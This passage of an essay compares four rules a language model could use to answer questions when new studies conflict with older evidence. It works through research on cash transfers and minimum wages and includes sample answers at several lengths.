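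A defender of the newest-first rule could restrict it to sound studies. University of Chicago Urban Labs did something similar for officials in Cook County, Illinois, by limiting its report to the OpenResearch trial, Baby's First Years and a pilot in Compton, California. Even those three had differing results on employment, so a model would still need a reason to lead with one of them. Size wouldn't be a good enough reason, because the largest randomized pilot with published employment results, in Los Angeles, lost more than half its sample. Ranking the studies by soundness and relevance is already most of what a weighted judgment requires, so the model might as well tell the user about the other studies too.

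### Side by side

Some people would prefer that a model not judge the evidence at all:

1. Informed people disagree about how much weight each study deserves.
2. A model's own weighting may contain a bias that the user can't see.
3. A user who knows both findings can weigh them.
4. So the model should report both and stop there.

Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here's How People Spend It* quotes a real answer of this kind from Sara Kimberlin, who directs Stanford's Center on Poverty and Inequality. Asked about the fall in employment in the OpenResearch trial, she replied that some studies had found increases in employment, some no significant effect and some reductions. She also pointed out that employment had risen in both groups as the economy recovered from the pandemic.

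All of that is accurate, but readers couldn't weigh the studies without knowing which ones were large, which had lost many participants, and how big the increases and reductions were. The third premise fails unless the model supplies those details. The model also can't avoid judgment entirely, because it has to choose which findings to put next to each other.

Supplying the details makes the rule work when sound studies of the same question conflict, as they do on California's fast-food law. On cash, the details support one side so clearly that leaving out the verdict would only make readers work it out themselves.

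### Weighted judgment

1. Someone who asks whether cash reduces work wants the best available estimate.
2. The best estimate uses all the relevant evidence, with more weight on sounder and more relevant studies.
3. If the answer also states what the new study changed, the user can see whether the model ignored it or overreacted.
4. So the model should give a weighted answer and say how far the new study moved it.

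City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) comes close to this in discussing the June paper by Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez. The article is careful, despite its headline. It estimates from the paper's tables that minimum-wage increases reduce employment by around 1% on average, explains three disputed choices behind that figure, and predicts that the paper will "certainly not be the final word." It also names evidence that would help settle the dispute, such as whether employment was already falling before the increases. Its main omission is a comparison between the 1% and what a reader should have believed before the paper came out.

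Language models may be bad at weighing evidence. The experiments described earlier suggest that they keep too little of their prior, and that reading about four papers can change how confidently they write. Every rule requires some weighing, whether of reviews or of studies. A weighted answer at least shows the result, but most users won't check it for mistakes, so waiting for reviews is probably safer for a model that weighs evidence poorly.

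### Before and after the new studies

The table applies the rules to the question "does cash make people work less?" before and after the OpenResearch trial came out in July 2024. The answers for after the release use the trial's current figures.

| Rule | Before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for reviews | "Many studies find no clear effect, and the rest find a small reduction." | The same, plus "A single large trial has since found a fall of about 4 percentage points." |
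| Newest first | "No. A pilot with over 1,000 recipients found no significant effect." | "Yes. Employment fell by about 4 points." |
| Side by side | "Some studies find a small reduction and others find none." | "Many earlier studies found no clear effect. A new trial found a fall of about 4 points." |
| Weighted judgment | "Probably a little, by about 1% for each 10% of extra income." | "Probably a little, and perhaps slightly more than earlier research suggested." |

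The earlier weighted answer comes from *No Strings Attached*, Marinescu's 2018 review of unconditional cash in the United States and other rich countries. In the studies that found an effect, a 10% rise in income reduced labor supply by about 1%. The OpenResearch payments raised household income by about 40%, so that figure implies a fall of about 4%, compared with the 5% to 6% found in the trial.

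Even someone who ignored everything except the trial would therefore have moved only from 4% to 5–6%, while the newest-first answer moved from "no" to "yes" on the same evidence. Much of the apparent contradiction came from summarizing the older research as "no effect" when its best estimate was a small reduction.

For "does a higher minimum wage cost jobs?", the table uses the July 2025 paper on California as the new study.

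| Rule | Before the California paper | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for reviews | "Most studies find small losses or none, though reviewers disagree about what that shows." | The same, perhaps with the new paper as a single study |
| Newest first | "No. A study of 138 state increases found no net loss of jobs." | "Yes. Fast-food employment in California fell by 2.7% relative to other states." |
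| Side by side | "Some studies find losses and others don't." | "Some studies find losses, including a new one from California, and others don't." |
| Weighted judgment | "Past American increases have cost few jobs or none." | The same, plus "A new study points to a small loss in California's fast-food industry." |

A study of one industry in one state shouldn't change an answer about minimum wages in general much. If the user had asked about California's law, the study would have deserved much more weight, because little else had been written about that law. The paper by Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez is a better reason to revise the general answer, from "few jobs or none" toward "probably a few", because it reanalyzes all 138 state increases.

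### A study that MIT disavowed

In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper about the use of AI at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams with AI produced 44% more new materials and filed 39% more patents than teams without it. Futurism lists The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic among the publications that covered it, and quotes the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu calling it "fantastic."

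MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, published on May 16, 2025, said that the university had no confidence in the paper's data or in "the veracity of the research." Acemoglu and David Autor, another MIT economist, added that nobody should rely on the paper's findings.

For those six months, a newest-first model would have led with the 44% when asked whether AI speeds up research. A weighted judgment might have done almost as badly, because the formulas for weighting studies assume that the data are real, and the paper looked credible from the outside. According to the newsletter The BS Detector, the student's website reported an invitation from a top economics journal to revise the paper. The newsletter's writer had seen the press coverage but hadn't read the paper, because the results "seemed unsurprising." Any method that starts from a prior has this weakness, since people and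 models tend to check a finding less carefully when they expected it.

Waiting for reviews does best here. A user would have heard nothing about the paper, or heard about it as a single study. The rule still doesn't fully protect users, because a review written that winter could easily have included the paper. Acemoglu and Autor noted that the literature on AI and science already discussed it extensively.

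After MIT's statement disavowing the paper, a model should give the paper no weight. The paper isn't evidence that AI fails to help researchers either, so the model should answer general questions about AI and research as if it had never appeared, without mentioning it. If someone asks about the paper, the model should explain the disavowal. A model that checked only for a withdrawal notice might have missed the problem. When MIT published its statement, it had asked the site hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn, but MIT understood that only the author could request this, and the author hadn't.

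### A study the model has never seen

GPT-6 Astra's training text ends in April 2026, so without search it wouldn't know about the June paper by Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez. A newest-first answer could present the Berkeley paper from April as the latest research and tell the user that higher minimum wages don't cause job losses. The weighted answer, "few jobs or none," would be only slightly out of date, because it rests on dozens of studies and one more wouldn't change it much.

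The model should still date its answer with a short phrase such as "As of April 2026," so the user knows to look for studies published after that. A side-by-side answer needs a date as much as any other, since a missing study may be the strongest evidence for one side.

### One word, or agreement

When a user wants a one-word answer about cash transfers in the United States, "slightly" is better than "yes" because it gives the size of the effect as well as the direction. For job losses from the minimum wage, "few, if any" is better than "disputed," even though it exceeds the one-word limit. "Disputed" is true but leaves out the point on which most studies agree, that past increases didn't eliminate large numbers of jobs. If a form or program accepts only yes or no, the model should choose the likelier answer and explain it wherever the format allows.

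Other users paste in one study and ask the model to agree with them. Suppose someone supplies the OpenResearch paper and writes that it proves free money makes people lazy. A model following the newest-first rule would be tempted to agree, because the user has supplied a large, recent study. A better reply would be:

> The study supports part of that. Recipients were about 4 percentage points less likely to work than the comparison group and worked one to two hours less a week. But about seven in ten had jobs at the end. The study couldn't measure whether working an hour less is lazy. In poorer countries, cash has tended to increase work.

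The reply begins with what the user got right and gives the number that supports it. A reply to a user who pasted in the Economic Security Project's memo should do the same. It should acknowledge that some pilots did find gains in employment, then point out that the memo leaves out the main result of the trial with the best data.

### The cash answer at three lengths

One sentence is enough for most people who ask in passing:

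> Cash payments probably reduce employment a little in the United States. In a trial that paid low-income adults $1,000 a month from 2020 to 2023, employment was about 4 percentage points lower than in a comparison group (January 2026 estimate), but many earlier studies found no clear effect.

It contains the estimate, the setting, the date and the earlier finding, but has no room to explain why the results differ or what would change the answer. A paragraph of about 130 words can explain both.

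| Sentence in the answer | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Regular cash payments probably reduce work a little in the United States." | Answers the question and names the setting |
| "The best large trial paid low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month from 2020 to 2023, and it lowered employment by about 4 percentage points (plausible range 1 to 7), according to the January 2026 version of the paper." | Gives the estimate, its range and its date |
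| "Reviews of earlier research found either no clear effect or a small reduction." | Gives the earlier finding |
| "Most recent American pilots were too small to detect a change of this size, and many lost track of participants, so they don't really contradict the trial." | Gives the likely reason for the difference |
| "In poorer countries, cash has tended to increase work, perhaps because it pays for food, medicine or tools." | Shows where the answer stops applying |
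| "An equally careful trial outside the pandemic years could move the American estimate in either direction." | Says what would change the answer |

An analyst preparing a briefing needs the sources and the weak points as well:

> A guaranteed income of $1,000 a month would probably lower employment among low-income Americans aged 21 to 40 by a few percentage points. In the OpenResearch trial (Texas and Illinois, 2020 to 2023), the payments lowered it by 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 7.4), according to the January 2026 working paper by Vivalt and colleagues. Surveys alone show a fall of 2.3 points. Marinescu's 2018 review implies that payments this large reduce work by about 4%, compared with the 5% to 6% found in the trial, so the trial raises the estimate slightly and makes "no effect" harder to defend. Thirty randomized pilots reviewed by Corinth and Mayhew show an average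 gain of 0.8 points but a median fall of 0.5. Their payments averaged 40% of household income, about the same as in the trial, so payment size doesn't explain why the results differ. Small samples and attrition probably explain much of the difference. Crosta and colleagues find that cash increases work in low- and middle-income countries, so their result shouldn't be averaged with the American ones. A second large trial, with little attrition and in an ordinary economy, would do most to change this estimate. A benefit that shrinks as people earn more would probably reduce work further. Three years of payments can't show what people would do with a permanent income.

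Bad answers to the same question can be shorter and sound just as sure:

| Failure | Answer |
|---|---|
| Stale | "Research shows that almost no one stops working when they get cash with no strings attached." |
| Overreacting | "A major new study has overturned earlier research and shows that free money makes people quit their jobs." |
| Falsely balanced | "Some studies find that cash increases work and others find that it reduces work, so the question remains open." |

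The stale version follows the wording of an older article, the Roosevelt Institute's *What Happens When People Get Cash With No Strings Attached?* A reader could still defend it because the trial's estimate amounts to about one recipient in 24. But it omits the shorter working hours and implies that the best studies found no effect.

The overreacting version discards the older research, which had pointed to a reduction of nearly the same size. It also presents a lower employment rate as people quitting their jobs, although some recipients may have taken longer to find one.

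Everything in the falsely balanced version before its last clause is true. The version misleads because it gives pilots that lost a third of their participants the same weight as a trial that lost 4%, and possibly because it mixes countries where the effect really is different.

### Are these answers too long or too cautious?

Many people read only the first line of an answer, and an official with a vote that afternoon won't study confidence intervals. If the model puts three qualifications before the useful part, it has failed these readers, even if every qualification is correct.

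That is a good argument for putting the answer first, which all three versions do, but a weaker one for leaving out the rest. When space runs short, a model can first drop the statement of what would change the answer, then the reason for the difference, then the earlier finding. It should keep the estimate with its setting and date, because "cash reduces work by 4 points" is wrong for Brazil and may not match next year's version of the paper.

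The cash answer gives a direction and a size that a later trial could show to be wrong, so the charge of too much caution doesn't fit it well. It is also specific enough to plan with. If a city like those in the trial paid 1,000 people, it could expect about 41 fewer of them to be working, with a plausible range from 8 to 74.

The charge is fairer for the minimum wage. The answer "few jobs or none" will frustrate someone who wants to know which, but economists haven't settled that despite decades of data, and a firmer answer would take a side without good enough grounds.

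Weighted judgment looks like the best default for a model that can weigh evidence competently. The model should follow Wikipedia's practice of labeling a surprising result as a single study until other researchers have checked it, and should switch to the side-by-side rule when sound studies are balanced. This conclusion is based on arguments and a handful of cases. No study has yet given users answers written under each of the four rules and compared what the users came to believe.
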